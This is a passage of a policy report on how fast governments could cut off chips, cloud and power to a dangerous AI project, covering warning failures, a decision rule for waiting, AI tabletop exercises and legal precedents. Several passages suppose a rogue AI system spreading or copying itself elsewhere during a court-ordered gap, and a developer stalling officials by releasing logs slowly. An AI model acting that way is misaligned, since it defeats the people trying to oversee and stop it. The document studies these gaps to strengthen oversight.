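False alarms would be a problem for anyone who receives reports from AI developers. Suppose developers send in 200 alarming test results a year, and one of them reveals a real danger. Reviewers recognise a real danger 90 percent of the time, but they also pass 5 percent of the harmless reports on to the minister. The minister would then see about ten harmless reports a year and, in most years, the real one. Each report the minister saw would have about an 8 percent chance of revealing a real danger, even though the reviewers are good at their job.

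Wohlstetter's explanation covers the stages before officials accept a warning. It does not explain why governments acted weeks apart in the early months of COVID-19, when almost all of them had received the same notice within days.

### When the warning gets through

Alexander George and Jane Holl wrote about this second kind of failure in a 1997 paper for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, observing that leaders may resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a painful decision. Rwanda is the standard example. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN's peacekeepers there, cabled New York about an informant who had described hidden weapons and an order to register the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours.

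His superiors refused within a day, saying that a raid exceeded the force's mandate. Three months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia, and UN officials feared a repeat. The genocide began on 7 April, 86 days after the cable. A commission of inquiry would count those 86 days as delay, but headquarters had almost immediately decided not to act.

An explanation that rests on what leaders did not want to believe is hard to test. The best evidence comes from cases where the same people had the same information but some options had greater drawbacks than others. Two contrasts fit George and Holl's account well, although law and the vagueness of the reports explain part of each. In 2020 Washington was quick to restrict foreign travellers while the states were slow to restrict Americans, and in the summer of 2001 the government took precautions against al Qaeda abroad but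 not at home.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It found that decisions can come quickly when others accept somebody's authority as legitimate, and that responses fragment or stall when they contest it. It also found that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones, which matches the orders of 2001 and 2008.

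### Dangers without a deadline

In 2020, Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard gave the name "creeping crisis" to a threat that develops over a long time and is preceded by smaller events. Public attention to such a threat comes and goes, and the authorities do too little about it.

The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands fits the description. Extraction had been causing small earthquakes for years when one of magnitude 3.6 damaged homes in August 2012. In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator advised the government to cut production as much and as quickly as was realistic. The minister commissioned a year of studies first, and production rose in 2013. The first cut came in January 2014, and extraction ended only in October 2023. No single earthquake was severe enough to settle the debate over cutting production, and the treasury depended on the gas revenue.

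The idea has the same weakness as the collections of late lessons from CFCs and asbestos, because researchers apply the label to dangers that turned out to be real. Still, an AI project could plausibly become dangerous this way, through a series of incidents that each have an innocent explanation. Officials may also have to decide quickly about a slow danger if something else sets a deadline, as the supply of hens' eggs did in 1976.

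### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one man died. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported that four of the men, including the one who died, had caught a type of influenza normally found in pigs. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that hardly anyone under 50 had protection against it. By March investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, all at Fort Dix. They found no other outbreak anywhere in the world.

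*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which health secretary Joseph Califano commissioned, reconstructs what followed. The CDC's committee of vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in eggs and had just used their supply on another strain, so the government had about two weeks to order more. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but they never compared their figures. When Califano's predecessor, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown."

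One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to know what evidence would make the government stop and store the vaccine instead of injecting it. The CDC's director, David Sencer, who was chairing the meeting, did not pursue the question because vaccination takes two weeks to give immunity, and he and his staff thought influenza could cross a city in that time. His memo to Mathews offered four options but made three of them easy to reject, and it recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months.

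President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, 41 days after the laboratory's finding, and Congress provided $135 million. The programme slowed when insurers would not cover the manufacturers and Congress had to pass a law on liability. The first injections came on 1 October. On 16 December the government suspended the programme to investigate reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, and the pandemic never came. The next administration dropped the programme in March 1977.

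Fear of a false alarm did little to slow the officials involved, although people usually cite the episode as a warning against overreacting. The CDC's staff expected the public to be furious if a pandemic came and they could not get injections, and to accuse the agency of crying wolf if it did not come. They feared being unprepared more. A senior scientist at a sister agency recalled that he or a colleague had imagined people saying that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Sencer advised in his memo that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

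Acting was also easier for them than ordering a supply cutoff would be. Vaccination was voluntary, taxpayers bore the cost, and nobody stood to lose a business.

The fear of false alarms could still have affected later decisions. Health authorities progressively lost credibility because of the programme, Califano removed Sencer, and more than a year afterwards the people involved still flushed when they spoke about it. Earlier scares also made Boris Johnson sceptical in February 2020. But when another swine flu spread in 2009, American officials bought vaccine again. This time they decided separately whether to produce it and whether to use it, much as Alexander had wanted.

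### A rule for deciding whether to wait

Sencer's committee did not estimate what a few more weeks of evidence would be worth. A simple rule does this for a supply cutoff. Suppose that an order costs *C*, the feared loss is *L*, and the threat is real with probability *p*. Waiting a week has a chance *q* of exposing a false alarm and a chance *h* of letting a real threat become unstoppable.

If the alarm is false, waiting saves the cost of the order whenever the week's tests expose the mistake. If the threat is real, the government issues the same order a week later and pays the same cost, but it has run an extra risk of the full loss. So waiting is better when

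(1 − *p*) × *q* × *C* > *p* × *h* × *L*

Suppose an order would cost $50 billion and the feared loss is $5,000 billion. The threat has a 5 percent chance of being real, and if it is a false alarm, a week of tests has a 40 percent chance of showing that. Waiting a week then saves an expected 0.95 × 0.4 × 50, or $19 billion. If a real threat has a 2 percent chance of becoming unstoppable during that week, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 0.02 × 5,000, or $5 billion, so waiting is better. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $25 billion and acting immediately is better. The expected saving and loss are equal at 7.6 percent.

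The rule assumes that the order is worth its cost. In this example it is, because a 5 percent chance of losing $5,000 billion is an expected loss of $250 billion. If the chance were below 1 percent, the order would cost more than it saved, and the government should not issue it.

If a week of tests doesn't expose a false alarm, the threat is also more likely to be real. The table continues the example, assuming a 2 percent chance each week that a real threat becomes unstoppable.

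| Start of week | Chance that the threat is real | Expected saving from waiting another week | Expected loss from waiting another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $19.0bn | $5.0bn |
| 2 | 8.1% | $18.4bn | $8.1bn |
| 3 | 12.8% | $17.4bn | $12.8bn |
| 4 | 19.6% | $16.1bn | $19.6bn |

The government should wait three weeks and then sign the order unless tests have cleared the project. By then the tests would have exposed 78 percent of false alarms, but about 6 percent of real threats would have become unstoppable. Officials could agree to this deadline on the first day.

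This reasoning holds only if somebody is running the tests. If the government just waits for news, and the chance of exposing a false alarm falls to 5 percent a week, the expected saving in the first week drops to $2.4 billion and the government should act at once. A government can reasonably take three weeks to investigate even when it would be wrong to wait three days for a meeting.

There is often a third choice. Suppose the government can suspend the project's supplies for one week at a cost of $2 billion, and the project recovers completely if the suspicion proves false. The tests go ahead as before, but a real threat has almost no chance to grow. The suspension is better than leaving the project alone, which has an expected loss of $5 billion, and better than the full order. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related point in 1974 about building on wilderness. When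 one choice can be undone and the other cannot, the chance of learning more later is a reason to prefer the reversible one.

### What the numbers leave out

People would disagree about every number. If the weekly risk of losing control is 2 percent, the government should wait when the threat has less than about a 17 percent chance of being real. If the weekly risk is 10 percent, that threshold falls to about 4 percent. A panel as divided as the vaccine advisers of 1976 would have members whose estimates fell above and below either threshold.

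A very large feared loss also outweighs everything else in the calculation. If *L* is $100,000 billion, roughly a year of the world's output, a 1 percent chance that the threat is real is just enough to justify acting immediately, even at the lower weekly risk. Anyone who can tell a frightening enough story could use the calculation to justify immediate action. The calculation also treats each warning separately. In the example of the 200 test results, a government that cut off every project whose report reached the minister would issue about ten needless orders for each useful one. After the third or fourth needless order, judges and cloud companies would probably be less cooperative.

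The rule also assumes that the order works. If the project has computers abroad and a cutoff would prevent only half the loss, the expected loss from waiting falls by half, which makes further investigation more attractive.

The rule's biggest omission is that different people bear the costs. The project, its investors and its customers would bear most of *C*, starting on the day of the order, while *L* would fall on the public, possibly in other countries. Suppose the minister who signs the order is protecting her reputation. She expects voters to hold her responsible for the whole cost of a needless order but only a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe, because the developer would take most of the blame. With a 10 percent weekly risk, she would compare $19 billion for acting with $2.5 billion for waiting, and she would wait, although the public would be better off if she acted. In 1976 the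 incentives favored acting, because the CDC expected to take the blame for any deaths and someone else was paying for the vaccine.

Her position is worse if her own government has invested in the developer, as it had in the scenario used in the exercises with German, Dutch and French officials. According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and turning on a strategic asset. The investment did not change the danger, but it gave the officials who had to sign the order more to lose by signing.

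### When players did not know who was responsible

Governments have little experience with such decisions about AI, so much of the evidence about how officials would reason comes from tabletop exercises. RAND ran or helped to run the best-documented ones. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in 1995 of an earlier version about a conflict with Iran. In the current American version, a facilitator plays the president's national security adviser. The players receive a briefing with options prepared by fictional staff, then recommend to the president how to respond. The facts then change in a second turn.

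| Exercise | Runs | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, United States, 2025 | 4 | An attack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. | A week later analysts confirm that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide. |
| Two Moonshots, United States, 2025 | 6 | Intelligence agencies report a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. |
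| European exercises, 2026 | 3 | Criminals exploit FlowGPT, a model that the players' own government has backed, for cyberattacks. | An equally capable model appears that anyone can download, with few safeguards. |

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND found that the players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The players wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response, because a government could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help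 at the same time.

They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Isolating a data centre is close to a supply cutoff, which suggests that officials can order a cutoff before they agree on who is to blame, provided they know which buildings to isolate. The players did not know which ones, and they asked for a list of what to unplug first. In every run they also questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown.

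Players hesitated when they were unsure who was responsible, but when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they hurried and leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A real government would be unsure about both at once.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes similar hesitation in exercises where American policymakers played through deadly cyberattacks by different attackers. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack (report reposted by Republic of Agora, 2025). One player summed up the plan as "hurry up and wait".

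Officials have less need to identify an attacker when the remedy is the same whoever is responsible. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and an independent researcher had stopped it by that evening by buying an internet domain name. Only much later did governments blame a group linked to North Korea. But an order to cut off an AI project has to name a target. If agents are attacking from rented computers at a dozen cloud companies, officials first have to find out whose agents they are.

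An opponent can exploit officials' uncertainty. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played through a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent attacked ports and then the software that schedules cargo. The port disruptions lasted only three to five days, but they used up leaders' attention while the leaders were trying to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. A developer that wanted to keep its project running could cause similar doubt with much less effort, for example by releasing its logs a few at a time.

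### How much time players thought they had

In Two Moonshots the players disagreed about how long the United States had to respond, depending on what they meant by AGI. The players in a hurry were those who expected AGI to give its first owner a decisive lead. According to the summary by Predd and colleagues, players often wanted the government to invest more and loosen energy regulation, and some wanted it to give companies access to classified data. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

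So officials who believe that time is short will not necessarily order a cutoff sooner, and may even give the project more electricity. These players were weighing the loss from stopping an American project while a Chinese one continues, which the numbers above leave out of the decision rule. If that loss were large enough, waiting would look better in any week, however dangerous the project seemed.

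The other exercises also depended on judgments that the players could not settle during play. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 119 participants over ten runs dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. The players argued about whether to restrict the AI models or pursue the people misusing them. The European players had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over a model that anyone could already download, so the time for an effective order passed between turns, while they were still discussing the first problem.

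The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies through several years of competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it. The findings are based on the recollections of the three people who led the games, collected in structured interviews, and the chip result partly reflects how they wrote the rules.

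### What role-play cannot measure

None of these exercises measured how long a decision takes. Girven, who described RAND's programme in 2025, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction, and the design suits that goal. Each session ends after two hours whether or not the players agree. The players receive options that are already drafted, which removes most of the fourth and fifth stages of a real decision. They also face no calls from company lawyers, no court that can suspend the order, and no risk of losing their jobs for signing it.

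The players also differed from a real cabinet. RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and mixed them with its own analysts. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. A real cabinet would include several people who had never thought about the subject, which would probably make the discussion longer. Players can also be bolder in a game than they would be in office, because the 26 deaths in Los Angeles and the bankruptcies are imaginary.

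The exercises are more reliable about which questions stop a discussion. American, German, Dutch and French players, in separate rooms and with different scenarios, all wanted an independent way to check what an AI system could do. Their agreement is useful evidence about the third stage, though RAND helped design all of those scenarios. An exercise in April 2025 came closest to the problem of contested evidence by giving players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant who concluded there was "no plan, no manual" for such an event. It does not report how long the players took or what they decided.

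Most importantly, a game's designers decide when the players learn the truth. The script of Robot Insurgency had the players learn who was responsible after exactly one week. Five months after the real attack on the USS Cole, the CIA still had no firm answer about who was responsible.

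## The legal routes to cutting off an AI project's supplies

Players in the tabletop exercises chose from options that staff had already drafted, but real officials have to find a law that covers the supplier and someone with the power to sign the order. In the United States, whether they can do so depends mostly on where the project is. The Commerce Department can act within a day to stop chips going to a laboratory in Shenzhen. No federal law clearly allows anyone to stop the same company from delivering the same chips to a laboratory in Texas, though bills pending in Congress would change that.

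### Export orders

The fastest American order is the is-informed letter, a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, telling one company that named exports now need a licence. The requirement starts on receipt, and BIS can then refuse the licence. Regulations let a senior official give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. A letter can cover goods that no rule restricted before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), and BIS sometimes sends letters while it is still writing the rule. It also sends milder notices, such as the "red flag" letters that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) covers.

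Few people have to agree before BIS sends a letter. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The fastest known case is the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which took one day. At the hearing, members of both parties complained about how BIS was using its powers, and the committee's senior Democrat objected to making policy through private letters. Each letter binds only the company that receives it, so to cut off a project, BIS has to write to every one of its suppliers.

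Companies have little chance of overturning an is-informed letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute. No court is known to have struck down such a letter. Chip companies also have good reason not to sue the Commerce office that issues the letters, because they need licences from it every month.

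The Entity List is a public blacklist of organisations, nearly all of them foreign. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to anyone on it. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote. It needs specific facts suggesting that the organisation threatens national security or foreign policy, but not proof of an offence. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Commerce listed dozens of Russian military organisations, after months of preparation. When the textile company Changji Esquel challenged its listing, a federal appeals court refused in July 2022 to suspend the listing.

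Politics can keep a government from using a legal power it has. S&P Global reported that BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 by CSIS's count. The gap began around the time the United States and China agreed to a trade truce.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to factories abroad. It treats a foreign-made item as American if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose main equipment depends on them. Nearly every advanced chip plant has such equipment, including TSMC's. Once BIS specifies the customers or the kinds of chip covered, it can require TSMC to get an American licence to sell chips from Taiwan to China.

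BIS can also issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods, including spare parts. An assistant secretary signs it without a hearing. BIS's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* records that the Russian airline Aeroflot lost its privileges on 7 April 2022, effective immediately, for 180 days. BIS then renewed the order several times. Officials must show that the order will prevent an imminent violation of export rules, so BIS might be able to use one against an AI project that smuggled chips, but not against a project just because it was dangerous.

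Under US export law, BIS has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export, so a foreign project that loses its chip deliveries can still rent the same chips in an American data centre. Stopping the rental usually requires a different law.

### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Treasury or Commerce Department then writes the detailed orders. If the Treasury blocks a foreign project, American companies have to stop selling it cloud services, maintenance and nearly everything else.

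Companies may cut off a customer sooner and more completely than the law requires. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other cloud services, although the sanctions did not bind anyone in India. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about eight days after cutting them off.

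On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority read the power to "regulate" imports as excluding taxation. The ruling did not change the act's other powers, including those to "block", "prohibit" and "prevent". When evidence is disputed, the most useful is the power to block property during an investigation, because the government can freeze the property before it has established the facts.

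An order of doubtful legality can also stay in force for months while courts review it. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but stays kept them in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case almost nine months later.

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought that unnecessary, so this part of the opinion isn't binding. But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more suspicious when officials claim a large new power under an old statute. Officials would be making such a claim if they used the 1977 act to shut down an American laboratory.

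Such a case would also have to meet the requirement of a foreign threat. A stolen model or a foreign intelligence operation might meet it, but an accident inside an American company would not, even if the company's chips came from Taiwan and some of its money from Abu Dhabi.

In February 2006 the Treasury used its power to block assets while it investigates, freezing those of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of supporting the Palestinian group Hamas. A federal judge ruled in August 2009 that the Treasury had violated the charity's constitutional rights. By then KindHearts had been unable to operate for three and a half years.

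### Six supply orders, timed

Governments have ordered several large supply cutoffs since 2018, all against foreign targets. The delays below start from the first datable sign that officials were worried about that supply or customer, though several of these starting points are debatable.

| Order | First official concern | Order issued | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei joins the Entity List | 13 February 2018, US intelligence chiefs warn the Senate | 16 May 2019 | 457 days |
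| Foreign-made chips for Huawei, full ban | the same | 17 August 2020 | 916 days |
| Letter to Nvidia on its A100 and H100 chips | 8 April 2021, US blacklists Chinese supercomputing groups | 26 August 2022 | 505 days |
| Letter to Nvidia on its H20 chip | 29 January 2025, press reports that officials are discussing limits | 9 April 2025 | 70 days |
| Letters on chip-design software | 4 April 2025, China restricts rare-earth exports | 23 May 2025 | 49 days |
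| Freeze of Russia's central bank reserves | 2 November 2021, CIA director warns Moscow over its troop build-up | 28 February 2022 | 118 days |

A US House committee called the Chinese telecoms company Huawei a security threat in 2012. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, days after trade talks with China had stalled. Counting from 2012, the delay would be nearly seven years, but the evidence against Huawei was in dispute throughout. As late as January 2020, Britain decided that the company could keep a limited role in British mobile networks.

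Within weeks of that order, American companies were again selling Huawei some goods that they made abroad with little American content, and TSMC was still making Huawei's chips. BIS first used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in May 2020, but only for chips that Huawei had designed itself, and it allowed 120 days for orders already in production, which Huawei used to stockpile. In August BIS widened the rule to other chips, and TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent the following year. An estimate of how long it took to cut off Huawei's chips should therefore use the 916 days to the August rule, since the order issued after 457 days was only a partial measure.

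The 2022 letter to Nvidia required licences to export two chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose $400 million of sales that quarter. Its rival AMD received a similar letter. Six weeks later Commerce issued a general rule for advanced chips, and Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for China that the rule didn't cover. Commerce closed that gap a year after the first rule, in an update set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

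The H20 was the next chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. Some officials in the previous administration had wanted to restrict it even before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after which concern about the chip rose sharply. Nvidia expected the April letter to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences after all.

Designing an advanced chip requires software from a few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. BIS began sending them letters on 23 May 2025, eleven days after a truce in the trade war, because American officials thought China was not releasing rare earths as it had agreed. It withdrew the letters on 2 July, after 40 days, when the two sides settled the dispute. The letters were bargaining tools, and nobody had to resolve a technical argument before sending them, so their speed is good evidence of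 how quickly officials can draft and sign letters but poor evidence of how long they take to accept a warning.

From November 2021, American intelligence pointed to a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and officials in Washington, Brussels and London spent months preparing sanctions together. According to press accounts in spring 2022, the package they had agreed did not include a full freeze of the Russian central bank's reserves, which many of them thought too extreme. Leaders adopted the freeze after Russia invaded, announcing it on Saturday 26 February and issuing the orders on Monday, four days after the invasion began. The orders immobilised about $300 billion.

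The planning seems to have saved time mainly because officials already knew each other, had shared drafts and had argued about the risks to banks. The American order was also easy to issue because President Biden had declared an emergency over Russia in April 2021, and the head of a Treasury office needed only to sign a directive under it. In the EU, all 27 governments had to agree.

The two days between announcement and order did little harm because markets were closed. An AI project that heard on a Saturday of a coming cutoff could spend the weekend copying its model to other computers.

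### When the project is American

Export law gives the government some power over an American developer, because letting a foreigner access controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. The letter to Anthropic relied on this rule. Export law can interrupt a company's sales to foreigners, but it cannot stop Nvidia from delivering chips to a data centre in Ohio.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to filling the gap. The president can use it to put government orders ahead of private ones, and to allocate materials, services and facilities in the interest of national defence. President Obama delegated the power over most industrial goods to the Commerce Department in 2012. Commerce's regulations describe one kind of allocation order that can direct a person to "refrain from" certain actions, and another that limits how much of a material can go to a particular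 use. Under that wording, an official could tell Nvidia not to supply one customer, and perhaps tell a cloud company not to rent to it.

Governments have almost always used the Defense Production Act to obtain goods, and allocation orders have been very rare since the Korean War. The closest recent example was in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency began holding back exports of masks and gloves four days after a presidential memo. The act also restricts the government's control of the general civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence. A judge would ask whether denying chips to one lawful buyer is related to defence production. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so officials would have to check that they were still in force.

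Other powers over cloud services are narrower. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. President Roosevelt used it in the Second World War, but it is unclear whether the act covers a data centre. A court can act quickly if there is evidence of a crime. In April 2011 the Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order that let it replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers. If a project's agents were breaking into other people's systems, prosecutors could ask a judge for a similar order.

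Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, without a hearing. Secretaries have signed such orders on the same day a grid operator asked for them, as in the Texas freeze of February 2021. The section is meant to keep electricity flowing and does not mention any authority to disconnect a customer. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used the section to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres. Running on those generators can take a site off the grid without turning its computers off.

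Another section, from 2015, lets the energy secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. It covers electronic attacks, so it might justify disconnecting a project that was attacking power companies. No president is known to have declared such an emergency.

States have more direct control over who gets electricity. On 3 August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of its grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection before any of them moved forward. Requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The same day, ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts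 or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The pause came 54 days after Abbott's first directive on the subject, on 10 June.

A 2025 state law had already imposed disclosure and curtailment duties on users of that size, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so ERCOT had a legal framework to build on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, with no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the regulator shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November. The grid pause had shown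 no public sign of ending by 28 November.

The pause is a useful precedent for an order that stops a project from growing. It applied to a whole industry because of its electricity and water use, and sites already running kept their power. A governor who wanted to disconnect one running data centre because of its software would need a different legal basis, and even then the project might keep running on its own generators.

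### Europe: withdrawing a model, freezing a company

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To demand risk reduction, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. It may also open a dialogue with the provider before making a request. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court challenge doesn't suspend the measure unless a judge orders it. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is no record of how quickly it uses them. Article 93 doesn't cover chips, cloud capacity or electricity, and a project could keep running its model privately after withdrawing it from sale.

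The Netherlands has used a much broader power. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. The act dates from 1952, and no minister had used it before. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the act lists hardly any conditions a minister must meet. Karremans could also block or reverse company decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

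The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive was about to move its European production abroad. The government did not take the company's shares, although its intervention is usually called a seizure. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under an administrator, in a separate case brought by company officials. On 11 February 2026, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026), the judges ordered an investigation of the company and kept those measures in place. The minister's order played no role in that decision, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, so the ruling did not settle whether the order was legal.

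The delay depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting event | Time to the order |
|---|---|
| Late 2023: Nexperia asks the ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company | nearly two years |
| 2 December 2024: Washington puts Wingtech on the Entity List | 302 days |
| 12 June 2025: American officials tell the Dutch that the chief executive will almost certainly have to go | 110 days |
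| 29 September 2025: Washington extends its restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia | 1 day |

The dates come from van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025), Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) and DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The government attributed the order to the chief executive's conduct, not the American rule, so the one-day figure may be partly a coincidence.

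China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which threatened car factories across Europe. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days. The Dutch government called this a constructive step after talks with Beijing (*Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Nexperia still has to tell the minister about transfers of technology and equipment between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff. The dispute continued after the suspension, and in August 2026 a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026).

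A Dutch minister could probably use the act to stop an AI company from moving its chips or models abroad. But the act is meant to keep goods available in an emergency, so an order to switch computers off would be much harder to defend.

### How long a court could suspend an order

American judges have intervened at very different speeds, and higher courts have sometimes reversed them within a day.

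| Order | Time until a judge blocked it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| President Truman seizes the steel mills, 8 April 1952 | 21 days | An appeals court let the seizure continue the next day. The Supreme Court ended it on 2 June. |
| Commerce bans transactions with TikTok, 18 September 2020 | 9 days for downloads, 42 days for web hosting | The injunctions stood until President Biden withdrew the underlying order in June 2021. |
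| Pentagon lists the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, 14 January 2021 | 57 days | The government dropped the listing in May. |

The TikTok case is the closest precedent for a cloud cutoff. The order, issued under the general emergency powers in IEEPA, would have barred American companies from hosting the Chinese-owned app starting on 12 November 2020. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked it on 30 October, partly because IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". An AI developer whose model produces text would certainly try the same argument. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that specifically barred hosting and distributing TikTok unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025.

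Based on these few cases, a rich American developer could probably get a first ruling within one to three weeks. If the judge blocked the order, a higher court might restore it in a day, as in 1952, or the injunction might last eight months, as it did for TikTok. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but they are less likely to when the statute fits badly and the company can show that the order would ruin it. Even a short gap in enforcement matters. The steelworkers went on strike as soon as the first judge ruled, and a dangerous AI system could use a day with its power back on to copy itself elsewhere.

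A government can reduce this risk by making the order short-lived. Hesse's reactor order expired long before the courts found it unlawful, and a one-week suspension of a project's supplies might end before the first hearing. A temporary restraining order could still block the suspension, but the company would have less harm to show.

### The routes compared

Fastest past use is measured from the nearest trigger event unless the table gives another starting point.

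| Power | Who signs | What it reaches | Fastest past use | Record in court | Against a domestic project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
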